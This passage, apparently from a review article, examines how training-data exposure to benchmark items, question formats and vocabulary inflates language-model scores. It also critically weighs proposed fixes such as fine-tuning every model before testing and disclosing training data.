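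Meta used the same approach for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports high overlap and high estimated gains on PIQA and HellaSwag, two tests of common sense, but virtually no gain on Natural Questions, although 52% of its items matched the training data. Exposure to those items may have had no effect, the matches may have been false, or the matched questions may have been harder. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* compared matched and clean items for more than 20 models and also found that models did not uniformly score higher on the matched ones.

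*Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* shows that comparing a model's scores on "clean" and "dirty" questions can badly underestimate the effect of exposure. Jiang, Liu and colleagues added every SQuAD question, with its answer, to the training data of a small model. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, rose from 9.1 to 11.5. They then sorted the questions with the matching rule that Meta had used for Llama 2, which labelled some of them "clean" even though the model had seen them all. The model scored 9.9 on the "clean" questions and 10.2 on the "dirty" ones, so anyone who had only this model would have concluded that exposure hardly mattered.

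### Adding test items on purpose

Controlling the exposure is more reliable. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues pretrained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. Adding only the SQuAD passages and questions to the training data raised its F1 score by 0.7, while adding the answers as well raised it by 2.4. On several tests, scores rose with the number of copies of the test data up to about ten and then fell, and at 20 copies some were below those of the uncontaminated model. The models were too weak to support many firm conclusions, since none of the small ones scored above 23.1% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%.

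Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, randomly assigned benchmark questions to different levels of exposure. They pooled seven multiple-choice benchmarks and filtered out near-duplicates, so that one question would not give away another. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training data and inserted others 4, 12, 32 or 144 times. Random assignment makes the groups equally hard on average, so the difference in scores between exposed and held-out questions measures the effect of exposure.

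The table shows results for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio comes from the "Chinchilla" scaling law, a rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation.

| Parameters | Held-out accuracy | Gain from 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | +5.9 | +14.7 | +38.5 | +54.2 |
| 350 million | 44.7% | +11.0 | +25.2 | +44.5 | +50.8 |
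| 774 million | 49.2% | +15.6 | +32.1 | +43.8 | +46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | +15.6 | +30.3 | +39.8 | +43.3 |

Four copies is not much. For the 774-million-parameter model, a single copy of 10,000 questions takes up about 0.003% of the training data.

Larger models gained more than smaller ones from four copies of the exposed questions but less from 144, because at 144 every model answered about 95% of them correctly and the larger ones had started higher. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues found a similar pattern in their estimates. Larger Llama models seemed to gain more from exposure on hard benchmarks such as MATH, but less on easier ones such as TriviaQA, where they already did well.

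In *Hubble* (2025), researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the data included inserted material such as test items. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test item raised accuracy on the inserted items from HellaSwag, PIQA and PopQA, a factual quiz. Accuracy on other items from the same benchmarks mostly didn't improve, whereas in Spiesberger and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments the gains on MuSR had spread to unseen items. Such pairs are rare outside research, and *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) points out that a developer in practice has only the contaminated model.

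### What the leaked copy contains

In a translation test, the question is a sentence in one language and the answer is the same sentence in another, which makes it easy to leak a question without its answer. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, after removing the roughly 10% of test examples that were already in the data. To save computing time, they continued training partly trained versions of these clean models, mixing in test examples in 42 different ways for each size.

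Translations were scored with BLEU, which compares runs of words with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. When the training data included both the source sentence and its reference translation, laid out as in the test, scores rose by up to 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller. Including only one of the two had small and inconsistent effects. Including both in separate places raised scores more than including the reference translation alone, so the larger model in particular seems to have made some connection between them.

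Training on test pairs can also make a model better at translation in general, so some of the gain might have been real improvement. To check, the researchers used the following year's test, which they had not added to the data. For models that had seen complete pairs, the average gain was up to 26 points larger on the leaked test than on the later test, so most of the gain did not come from better general translation ability.

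The leak had no effect in languages that were otherwise missing from the training data. Even after training on 100 copies of each pair, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.3 on translation from Yoruba to English, compared with 1.4 without exposure. Apparently, leaked translations could improve its score only if it had already learned some of the language.

The effect of exposure also depends on format. *Hubble* inserted items from WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, into the training data as multiple-choice questions and then tested the model with fill-in-the-blank versions. Accuracy fell as the number of inserted copies rose. A leaked item can therefore lower a score if the model has learned to answer it in a different format.

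### How later training erodes the effect

Kocyigit and colleagues also varied when the test data appeared in training. When they inserted 100 copies of the German-to-English test early, the larger model's score rose by about 70 points, but the gain shrank to about 40 after 100,000 more training steps. Copies inserted late had a larger effect at the end of training, and copies spread evenly throughout had the largest. Bordt and colleagues also found the strongest effect when repetitions were evenly spaced. Accidental leaks in pretraining are probably spread out in this way, since developers normally shuffle the data.

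Training on enough new data can erase the effect of exposure to test questions. When Bordt and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on twice the Chinchilla amount of data, 12 copies of the questions raised its score by 18 points. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the same number of copies had no detectable effect. In another run, they inserted all the copies during one stretch of training, then continued with five more Chinchilla amounts of new text. By the end, the model had no advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times. When they instead continued by repeating the same 100 million tokens, part of the effect remained.

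They repeated the test on OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Training it on four copies of each of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. They then continued normal training for 13% of the remaining steps, which cut the gain by 87%, to about 2 points.

Part of the explanation is *weight decay*, a standard setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If the learning rate is γ and the weight decay is λ, the direct contribution of one update after *T* more steps is multiplied by

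(1 − γλ)^T.

With the illustrative values γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% of the update remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, the advantage on leaked questions faded faster. Bordt and colleagues used the formula to estimate that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and the largest Llama 3 model the first 10%.

They conclude that individual test questions quite likely don't matter in many recent training runs, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Their reassuring estimate for Llama 3 applies to only 10% of its data, and they tested no model above 7 billion parameters. Forgetting also gives little protection against leaks near the end of training, such as the ZebraLogic copies in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, because the model has little training left in which to forget them.

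### Multiple choice and written solutions

In a multiple-choice test, a small change in the probability of the right option can change the answer. A mathematics test, however, may require a solution hundreds of tokens long. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026, *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*) studied exposure to tests with long solutions by inserting from 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems, with solutions, into the pretraining data of models with 34 million to 344 million parameters.

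With up to about 10 copies, the models scored close to the uncontaminated baseline of almost zero, but their scores jumped at around 100 copies. For the largest model, 100 copies amount to about 140 million tokens, or 2% of its training data, far more than one would expect from an accidental leak.

The copies affected the models well before the scores changed. The researchers also measured the *loss*, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution. In almost all the models, a single copy lowered the loss below the level that they estimated unlimited training on clean data would reach. But to write out a memorized solution, a model has to get every token right. If it has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it will complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time.

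The measured effect of exposure depends heavily on *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, so two testers using different temperatures could measure very different effects in the same model. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models that had seen few copies of the test data, but cut the scores of heavily exposed models by a factor of up to 40. At 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

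Further training on fresh data weakened the effect, as in the other experiments. Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems reduced test loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies but increased it for models that had seen more. Those models seem to have learned some mathematics while forgetting memorized solutions, so a worse test result after fine-tuning may partly reflect an inflated score coming back down.

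The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, which they take as proof of memorization rather than reasoning. The result is good evidence of memorization in these models, but the uncontaminated ones solved at most 0.04% of the reworded problems, so they had almost no reasoning ability for exposure to improve. A more capable model might remember the method and apply it to a reworded problem. Yang and colleagues' much larger models did benefit from fine-tuning on reworded copies.

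### Questions that only exposure can answer

*LeakScale* (Divyansh Singh, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model can't work out the answers. One task asks for a Python function that selects records whose value is at least some threshold, and offers 3, 5, 7 and 9 as options. A private list links the task's key, an arbitrary code, to the correct threshold, and nothing in the task indicates which one it is. Software puts the model's choice into the function and checks the result on hidden data.

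There are 2,048 such families of tasks, half in Python and half in the database language SQL. For each model and language, Singh trained two *adapters*, small sets of extra parameters that modify an existing model. He trained adapter A on the answers to half of the families and adapter B on the answers to the other half. Every family therefore has a result with exposure and a result without, and subtracting one from the other cancels out the family's difficulty. Each version of the model gave 16 answers per task.

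| Model and language | Without exposure | With exposure | Gain | Gain, reworded task | Gain, renamed data fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

All twelve gains are statistically clear. The experiment is convincing evidence that exposure alone can raise a score, because no difference in the questions could have produced the gap. It is less convincing evidence of how much exposure raises a score.

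Without exposure the models could only guess, which leaves 75 points of room for improvement. Suppose a model recalls a leaked answer with probability *r* and otherwise performs at its unexposed accuracy *b*. The gain is then

r(1 − b).

Gemma's gain of 10.66 points in SQL corresponds to a recall rate of *r* ≈ 0.14. On a benchmark where a model would score 90% without exposure, the same rate would add only 1.4 points.

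Other choices affect the figures too. The adapters came from fine-tuning on data that repeated each answer 32 times in each of two formats, for 64 examples per family. That exposure is far more concentrated than a stray copy in pretraining. But Singh applied the adapters at only 28% to 44% of full strength, which presumably reduced the gains. With different settings, the experiment could have produced much larger or smaller numbers. Singh acknowledges that the figures don't estimate the average effect of natural leaks, and they don't estimate the effect on frontier models either.

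One explanation for the persistence under rewording is that the reworded tasks keep the same key and answer, so a model that has memorized the link between them can ignore the rest of the text. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, rewording changed the text that the models had memorized.

### Using benchmark release dates

These experiments show what exposure can do when researchers insert it deliberately. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for an effect from accidental leaks. They used eight 4-billion-parameter models that differ only in the year their web training data was collected, from 2017 to 2024. The contamination test is a side check in a paper mainly about how models acquire different kinds of knowledge.

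The six benchmarks in the study came out between 2018 and 2021. If people then copied the questions onto the web, models trained on later pages should assign higher probability to the correct answers. Later models might also differ for other reasons, so the researchers used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compared each benchmark's change after its release with the trend that all the benchmarks shared. The probability of correct answers fell very slightly after release instead of rising, and their probability relative to wrong answers did not detectably change.

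A search of 55 billion tokens of the training data found 13-word matches for only about 2–3% of the items compared. Most matches were with source pages, such as WikiHow articles, rather than copies of the test. Models from years with more matches did not assign higher probability to the matched items.

This is consistent with the controlled experiments, because the release-date test averages over all of a benchmark's items, whether or not they leaked. If 2% of the items had leaked and exposure had raised accuracy on them by 10 points, average accuracy would have risen by 0.2 points, which the test could easily miss. The search covered only ten files per year. The models were also trained only on filtered web pages, without the question-and-answer data that developers often add in later stages. Still, the result suggests that publishing a benchmark does not by itself inflate the scores of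 every model trained on later web text.

### What governs the size of the effect

Exposure can't raise a model's score by more than the gap between its unexposed accuracy and 100%. A model that would get 95% without exposure can gain at most 5 points. But a reported score of 95% doesn't mean the gap was small, because exposure may have produced part of that score.

A leaked test item affects a score most when it includes the answer in the test's format and the model is capable enough to use it. Short answers require less memorization than long solutions. Repetition strengthens the effect, and large amounts of new data afterwards weaken it, so the number of copies is hard to interpret without knowing how much training data there was and when the copies appeared.

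The size of frontier models should help them retain a leaked answer, but they also train on far more text, which should help erase it. The largest models in these pretraining experiments had 8 billion parameters, too few to show which effect is stronger at frontier scale. A few old copies in the pretraining data are probably less of a concern than answers that enter during post-training, when little training remains that could displace them.

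## Exposure to question formats, common words and popular subjects

Training data can also raise a model's scores without containing the test's questions, even in reworded form, if it exposes the model to the test's format, words or subjects.

### Newer and older models at equal compute

The best evidence on formats comes from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who tested 56 *base models* (pretrained but not post-trained) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into those from before and after November 2023 because, around then, developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining.

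To compare the two groups fairly, they had to allow for the amount of computation that went into each model. They estimated it as

C ≈ 6 × (parameters) × (training tokens),

measured in arithmetic operations. By this formula, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 2 trillion training tokens, took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The much smaller Llama 3 8B took nearly as many, about 7.2 × 10²³, because Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The researchers then fitted this equation to the scores:

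A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r.

*A* is the model's accuracy and *r* is the accuracy of guessing, which is 25% on MMLU. More compute doesn't raise accuracy until log *C* reaches the threshold *c_e*, after which accuracy rises linearly with log *C* at a rate α. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute. Suppose MMLU accuracy rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute above 10²² operations, and θ is 7 points. An older model with 10²⁴ operations should then score 25 + 20 = 45%, and a newer one 52%.

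The estimates of θ were 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models, many of which had started at the level of guessing, improved much more than the newer ones.

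Fine-tuning also changed how individual models compared. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better for their compute than Llama 2 or Pythia, an older family trained on the Pile. Afterwards, all three families performed about the same for their compute. On MMLU, the average model moved 4.8 places in the ranking and one moved 16. The researchers repeated the main comparison on 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, where gaps of 6.3 and 15.4 points fell to 0.1 and 2.7.

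### The same questions in two formats

Newer models might also have done well on MMLU because they had memorized leaked questions. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag. Testers usually give these to base models in "cloze" form, where the prompt contains only the question and the tester checks which of the possible answers the model rates as the most likely continuation. In MMLU's format, the prompt also lists the options with letters, and the model has to answer with a letter.

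The researchers tested the models on both benchmarks in both formats, then fine-tuned them on the multiple-choice data and tested them again. The table shows the gap between newer and older models at equal compute.

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

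The questions were the same throughout, so the newer models' lead depended on the format. Conversely, when the researchers put MMLU into cloze form, the gap fell from about 7 points to less than 1. They conclude that newer models score higher on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple choice, not necessarily because they know more.

The cloze result alone doesn't rule out memorized MMLU questions. In the *Hubble* experiments, models that had seen test items in one format did worse on them in another, so a model that had memorized MMLU as multiple choice might gain nothing in cloze form. Leaked questions are a less likely explanation for the HellaSwag result, because HellaSwag questions rarely appear in MMLU's format. Fine-tuning on questions from other tests also closed the gap, which suggests that the older models mainly lacked practice with the format.

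Keeping a test private doesn't prevent this kind of exposure. Access to GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, is restricted to prevent leaks, but newer models still scored 1.4 points higher on it than older ones. After the models were fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, the gap was 0.2 points.

How a tester presents questions can also change the ranking of the same models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own model rankings with those from HELM. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but only 0.25 on four where the model had to write out an exact label. The paper suggests the likely reason is that HELM included worked examples in its prompts, while the paper's own tests did not. This is weak evidence, because only three models appeared in both sets of results. With three models, swapping two adjacent ones in the ranking lowers the correlation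 from 1 to 0.5.

### What the vanishing gap can prove

The comparison by date is only a correlation, since newer models differ from older ones in many ways. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also used fine-tuning as an experiment, both to remove the gap and to create it. To create it, they fine-tuned a set of older models and compared them with the same models without the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than newer models had over older ones. Fine-tuning both groups afterward removed this lead too.

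So practice on the task can produce a gap of the observed size. The researchers couldn't see most of the training data, so they need two assumptions to conclude that practice did produce the gap between older and newer models. The first is that fine-tuning a finished model has much the same effect as mixing task data into its pretraining. To check this, they trained a classifier to tell older from newer models by their compute and GSM8K score. It was right 73.9% of the time, but only 52.5% once the older models had been fine-tuned, which is close to guessing. The second assumption is that practice eventually stops helping, so enough fine-tuning brings every model to the same level of preparation.

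The argument is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. The fine-tuning data for MMLU came from other tests, and the change of format gives independent evidence that format was the problem. For GSM8K, the models were trained on 600,000 mathematics problems three times, and some of them presumably got better at mathematics. If an older model catches up by getting better at mathematics, the newer model's ability was real but took little training to acquire.

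Removing a gap by fine-tuning also doesn't show which difference in training caused it. When the researchers grouped models by language instead of date, those trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning removed that gap as well. The researchers present this as a check on their results, but it could also mean that this much fine-tuning reduces many kinds of differences between models.

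On two harder benchmarks, fine-tuning left much of the gap, which fell from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, whereas most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the gap fell from 4.9 points before fine-tuning to 1.6 after and was no longer statistically significant. This supports their suggestion that the fine-tuning data was a poor match for the test, though newer models may also have some real advantage on harder problems.

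Fine-tuning also reduced the apparent progress since November 2023 to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. Progress here means improvement in the best scores at each level of compute, which ignores the cost of running a model. Llama 3 8B, for example, performs about as well as the much larger Llama 2 70B but is far cheaper to run.

### Emergent abilities

An *emergent* ability is one that small models seem to lack and that appears suddenly in larger ones. On MMLU, a standard example, models score no better than guessing until training compute reaches a certain level, and then they improve sharply. If abilities appear this way, developers can't predict from small models what a large one will be able to do.

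Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues retested only the older models at several points during fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. The table shows the compute at which MMLU scores began to rise above guessing, and how much of the variation in scores a straight line against log *C* explained.

| Practice questions | Compute at which scores start to rise | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
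| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

Training on 64,000 practice questions lowered the threshold by a factor of about 23, from roughly the compute of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. The smaller models apparently had some of the relevant knowledge already but couldn't use it to answer with a letter. On GSM8K, training on 320,000 practice problems lowered the threshold by a factor of about 17.

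Schaeffer and others had earlier offered a different explanation, arguing that emergence mostly comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit when a model moves closer to the right answer. They suggested instead using the Brier score, which is based on the probabilities a model gives to each option. But on MMLU in its usual format, the sharp rise remained even with the Brier score. Cloze questions gave a smoother curve, even when scored by accuracy.

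These results suggest that a sudden jump on a multiple-choice test may be a jump in the ability to handle the format. But the threshold still existed after 64,000 questions, though it had moved. For GSM8K, the practice problems may have taught small models new mathematics, so these results don't show whether the models had the ability all along.

### Training every model before the test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think nobody can effectively detect or forbid training on the test task. They compare it to training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave some runners an advantage. The organizers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up. The researchers propose that testers likewise give every model the same practice before testing it.

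In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026, first posted in 2025), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt fine-tuned 61 models separately on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They reasoned that if earlier training on similar questions had been distorting the rankings, different benchmarks should rank the models more similarly after this fine-tuning.

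They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. For two benchmarks, it looks at every pair of models and calculates

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite order) / (all pairs).

The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ranked 76% of model pairs in the same order before the training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had agreed only moderately before the training, with a τ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84.

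Agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that they are right. Benchmarks that ranked models by size alone would agree perfectly. The models in this study ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and after the training, a single factor that rose with pretraining compute explained 86% of the variation in scores. The study also excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve.

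They do have evidence that the training didn't simply create the new order. Before fine-tuning, they ranked the base models by how well they predicted text from 2025, which was too recent to be in any model's training data. This ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78). But larger models also usually predict text better, so size may explain part of the agreement.

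The choice of training data can greatly affect benchmark accuracy. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Some benchmarks, such as AIME, have no official training set.

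Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. They first train the model on that question with reinforcement learning. The model then answers each test question several times and is rewarded for matching its own most common answer, so this step doesn't use the correct answers. When they trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half, the scores on the two halves were almost the same. This suggests that the method doesn't work by fitting the model to particular questions.

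Wang and Heckel used the method to compare a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with versions that other researchers had post-trained for reasoning. In published results, the post-trained versions outscored the base model by 27 points on average. The gap almost disappeared after Wang and Heckel applied the method to all the models, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model, kept its lead. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But the method is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the post-training that some of the versions had received, so the base model may have caught up because it got similar training.

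### A model's potential and the product people use

One objection to fine-tuning models before testing them is that people do not use the fine-tuned versions. Someone who picks a chatbot to help with mathematics gets it with whatever relevant training its developer gave it. If one chatbot has had more of that training than another, its higher score is useful information, and fine-tuning the other before the test would hide a difference that the user will notice.

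Zhang and colleagues accept this, saying that their method measures a model's *potential* and that direct testing is still the way to find out whether a model is ready for use. Potential matters to a company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own data, or to a developer deciding which partly trained model to keep training.

They also argue that direct scores are a poor guide even for users with a particular job in mind, because benchmarks of the same skill often rank models differently and no benchmark matches a real job exactly. These are good reasons to distrust a single direct score, but they don't show that a ranking of fine-tuned models is a better guide to products that nobody will fine-tune. Testing that would require comparing both rankings with how well the unmodified models do real work.

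The method also requires more compute per test, though Zhang and colleagues expect to need fewer tests if the rankings agree. Many benchmarks no longer come with training data, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. The researchers think benchmark writers should supply the data and companies should allow fine-tuning. Until then, the method will mostly apply to models with downloadable weights.

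Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, make a different argument for it, based on developers' incentives. In their mathematical model, each developer has a language model of some underlying quality and can spend money on training it for the benchmark, and a higher rank brings a larger reward. On an ordinary leaderboard, a developer just behind a rival can overtake it with a little extra training, which gives the rival a reason to respond. Chen and colleagues prove that such a contest generally has no *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no developer could do better by changing only its own effort.

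They also prove that, under certain conditions, enough training by the tester produces a single equilibrium, in which developers do no extra training for the test and the ranking follows underlying quality. This happens because training for the test has diminishing returns. In their case study of one benchmark, after the tester had trained every model for 3,000 steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps, about 128 times as many, to change the ranking. The proof assumes that every developer knows the quality of its rivals' models and that one number captures a model's quality on the benchmark. Real competition is more complicated, but training for the test probably still has diminishing returns.

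### Common numbers and popular names

Practice with a format affects a whole test, while familiarity with words and subjects can help more on some questions than on others. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, looked for this effect in arithmetic. They counted how often each number appeared in the Pile, the corpus used to train GPT-J-6B, an early open model. They then compared the model's accuracy when a question's first number was among the most common 10% and when it was among the least common 10%.

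With two worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 35.9% of multiplication questions correctly overall, and its accuracy was 77.6 points higher on the common numbers than on the uncommon ones. For addition, overall accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the uncommon numbers had at most two digits and appeared in the Pile millions of times. Accuracy was more than 20 points higher when multiplying by 24 than when multiplying by 23.

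Someone who has learned multiplication should be able to multiply by 23 about as well as by 24, so the results are good evidence that the model hadn't learned a general method. They don't prove that frequency caused the errors, because the most common numbers include small and round ones such as 2 and 10, which are easier to multiply anyway. To separate the effects of frequency and difficulty, researchers would have to train models on corpora in which the same numbers appear at different rates. GPT-J is also far weaker than current models, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest.

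In a similar study of names, *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's training data. They then repeatedly asked two Olmo models which of two names was more popular, and used the answers to rank the names.

This ranking had a correlation with the number of mentions of 0.795 for the 32-billion-parameter model and 0.737 for the 7-billion-parameter model. These correlations are high in large part because of how the researchers chose the names. For each of the five types, they started with 5,000 names and kept only the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest. A ranking that put all the well-known names above all the obscure ones, but was otherwise random, would have a correlation of 0.75.

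The correlations within each group are more informative. For the larger model, they were 0.509 among the well-known names and 0.308 among the obscure ones. Visits to a name's Wikipedia page correlated less strongly with mentions, at 0.408 and 0.101. So the model's judgments seem to reflect how often names appear in its data, not only whether they are famous or obscure.

Mozafari and colleagues don't support their further claim that the models' judgments follow the training data more closely than they follow Wikipedia visits, because they compare the judgments and the visits only with the training data, never with each other. They also haven't shown that the number of mentions causes the judgments, although their title implies that it does. Famous people get more mentions, but the text about them also describes their fame, which a model could learn from a few good articles. The study didn't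 test whether the models answer questions about frequently mentioned names more accurately, so its relevance to benchmark scores is indirect.

### Replacing words in the test

Researchers can come closer to identifying a cause by changing the words while keeping the task the same. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) does this with tests of *compositional generalization*, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. In one test, SCAN, a model translates commands such as "turn left after jump twice" into a sequence of actions. The test designers keep certain words or combinations out of the training examples to see whether the model can handle them.

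This doesn't work as intended if those words were in a model's pretraining data. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the words with invented strings, retrained the models on the altered examples, and tested them again. Accuracy fell sharply for two pretrained models, T5 and BART, but not for models with no pretraining. This confirms a 2022 result by Kim, Linzen and Smolensky on another of the tests. The ranking of the models also changed.

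Only the words had changed, so that change must have caused the drop. The pretrained models had therefore relied on familiar vocabulary, and their original scores overstated how well they could combine unfamiliar words. It's less clear what the models had gained from pretraining. They may have learned how the missing words behave in sentences, which is the advantage the test was meant to exclude. Random strings may also be harder for a pretrained model to process, for example because it has to read them as several odd fragments.

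### Changing the training data

The strongest evidence on words comes from experiments that change the training data itself. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how well a corpus matches the vocabulary of a benchmark with *unigram cross-entropy*:

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w).

*Q*(*w*) is the word *w*'s share of all the words in the benchmark, and *P*(*w*) is its share of the corpus. If a word makes up one in every 1,024 words of the corpus, each use of it in the benchmark counts as 10 bits. If the word is half as common in the corpus, each use counts as 11 bits. The UCE is the average over all the benchmark's words, so a lower figure means a closer match. The measure ignores word order.

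The researchers trained models of up to 3.36 billion parameters from scratch on four corpora of web text and tested them on ten benchmarks. On every benchmark, models trained on corpora with lower UCE were more accurate. The researchers claim only an association, because the corpora also differ in genre and in how their creators filtered them.

They then varied only the selection of documents from a single source, FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They selected the 20% of documents that best matched the vocabulary of seven benchmarks. They trained three models on 70 billion tokens of this selection and three on 70 billion tokens of randomly chosen documents.

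| Parameters | Seven target benchmarks, random → selected | Four other benchmarks, random → selected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34 billion | 59.1% → 61.9% | 42.6% → 43.4% |
| 3.33 billion | 62.8% → 64.6% | 44.9% → 45.6% |

The gain was mostly on the target benchmarks. A second web collection, DCLM, gave larger gains, around 4 points for the smaller model. Leaked questions explain little of this. When the researchers removed DCLM documents that shared a 13-word run with a benchmark and repeated the selection and training, 3.40 points of a 4.13-point gain remained, though reworded questions could account for some of what remained.

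This experiment shows that the choice of documents caused the difference in scores, but it doesn't isolate the effect of words. Documents that share a benchmark's vocabulary are likely to share its subjects and style too, and any of these could have raised the scores. Vocabulary also isn't a reliable guide for every test, since UCE failed to predict which corpus would produce the best scores on tests of grammar, arithmetic or languages other than English. The experiments covered only base models on tests that compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so the effect might be weaker after post-training or on tests that require a written solution.

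Developers can use the same approach to raise their scores on purpose. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, then trains a classifier to extend the scores to the whole corpus. By default, it keeps the top 10% of the text. When Kim and colleagues tried this method with their seven benchmarks as the target, accuracy on those seven rose, but average accuracy on the other four fell. A developer who published only the scores for those seven would appear to have a model that is better overall.

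## The argument that a score cannot be interpreted without knowing exposure

A developer that picks its training text to match seven benchmarks can publish accurate scores on them, but a reader who doesn't know about the selection will draw the wrong conclusion. Zhang and colleagues make the much broader claim that evaluations "cannot be correctly interpreted" without knowledge of train-test overlap. They write that any developer who publishes results on public tests should also publish overlap figures or the training data itself.

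Others had come close to this view two years earlier. Rogers (2023), in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, argued that researchers can't fairly compare their model with one like GPT-4 unless they know that neither has seen the test data. Rogers advised them not to trust or produce benchmark results for models whose training data nobody can check for overlap with the test data, at least until a better solution appeared. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) urged people who write tests to refuse to evaluate closed models unless the company lets them keep the test data out of training.

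In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) worried more about contamination's effect on science than on leaderboards. A researcher who uses a contaminated model to test a hypothesis about language may publish a false conclusion and lead others to discard a true one. Sainz and colleagues wrote that the experiment is "completely invalidated" if the test's answers were in the training data. That goes too far, because if three answers out of a thousand leaked, the other 997 questions are still a good test, though a reader has to know that only three leaked.

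### Four premises

The argument rests on four premises:

1. People use scores as evidence about problems that the model has not met.
2. Exposure can raise a score without an equal gain on such problems.
3. Exposure differs between models and between test items, by amounts that outsiders don't know.
4. Outsiders have no adequate substitute for information about the training data.

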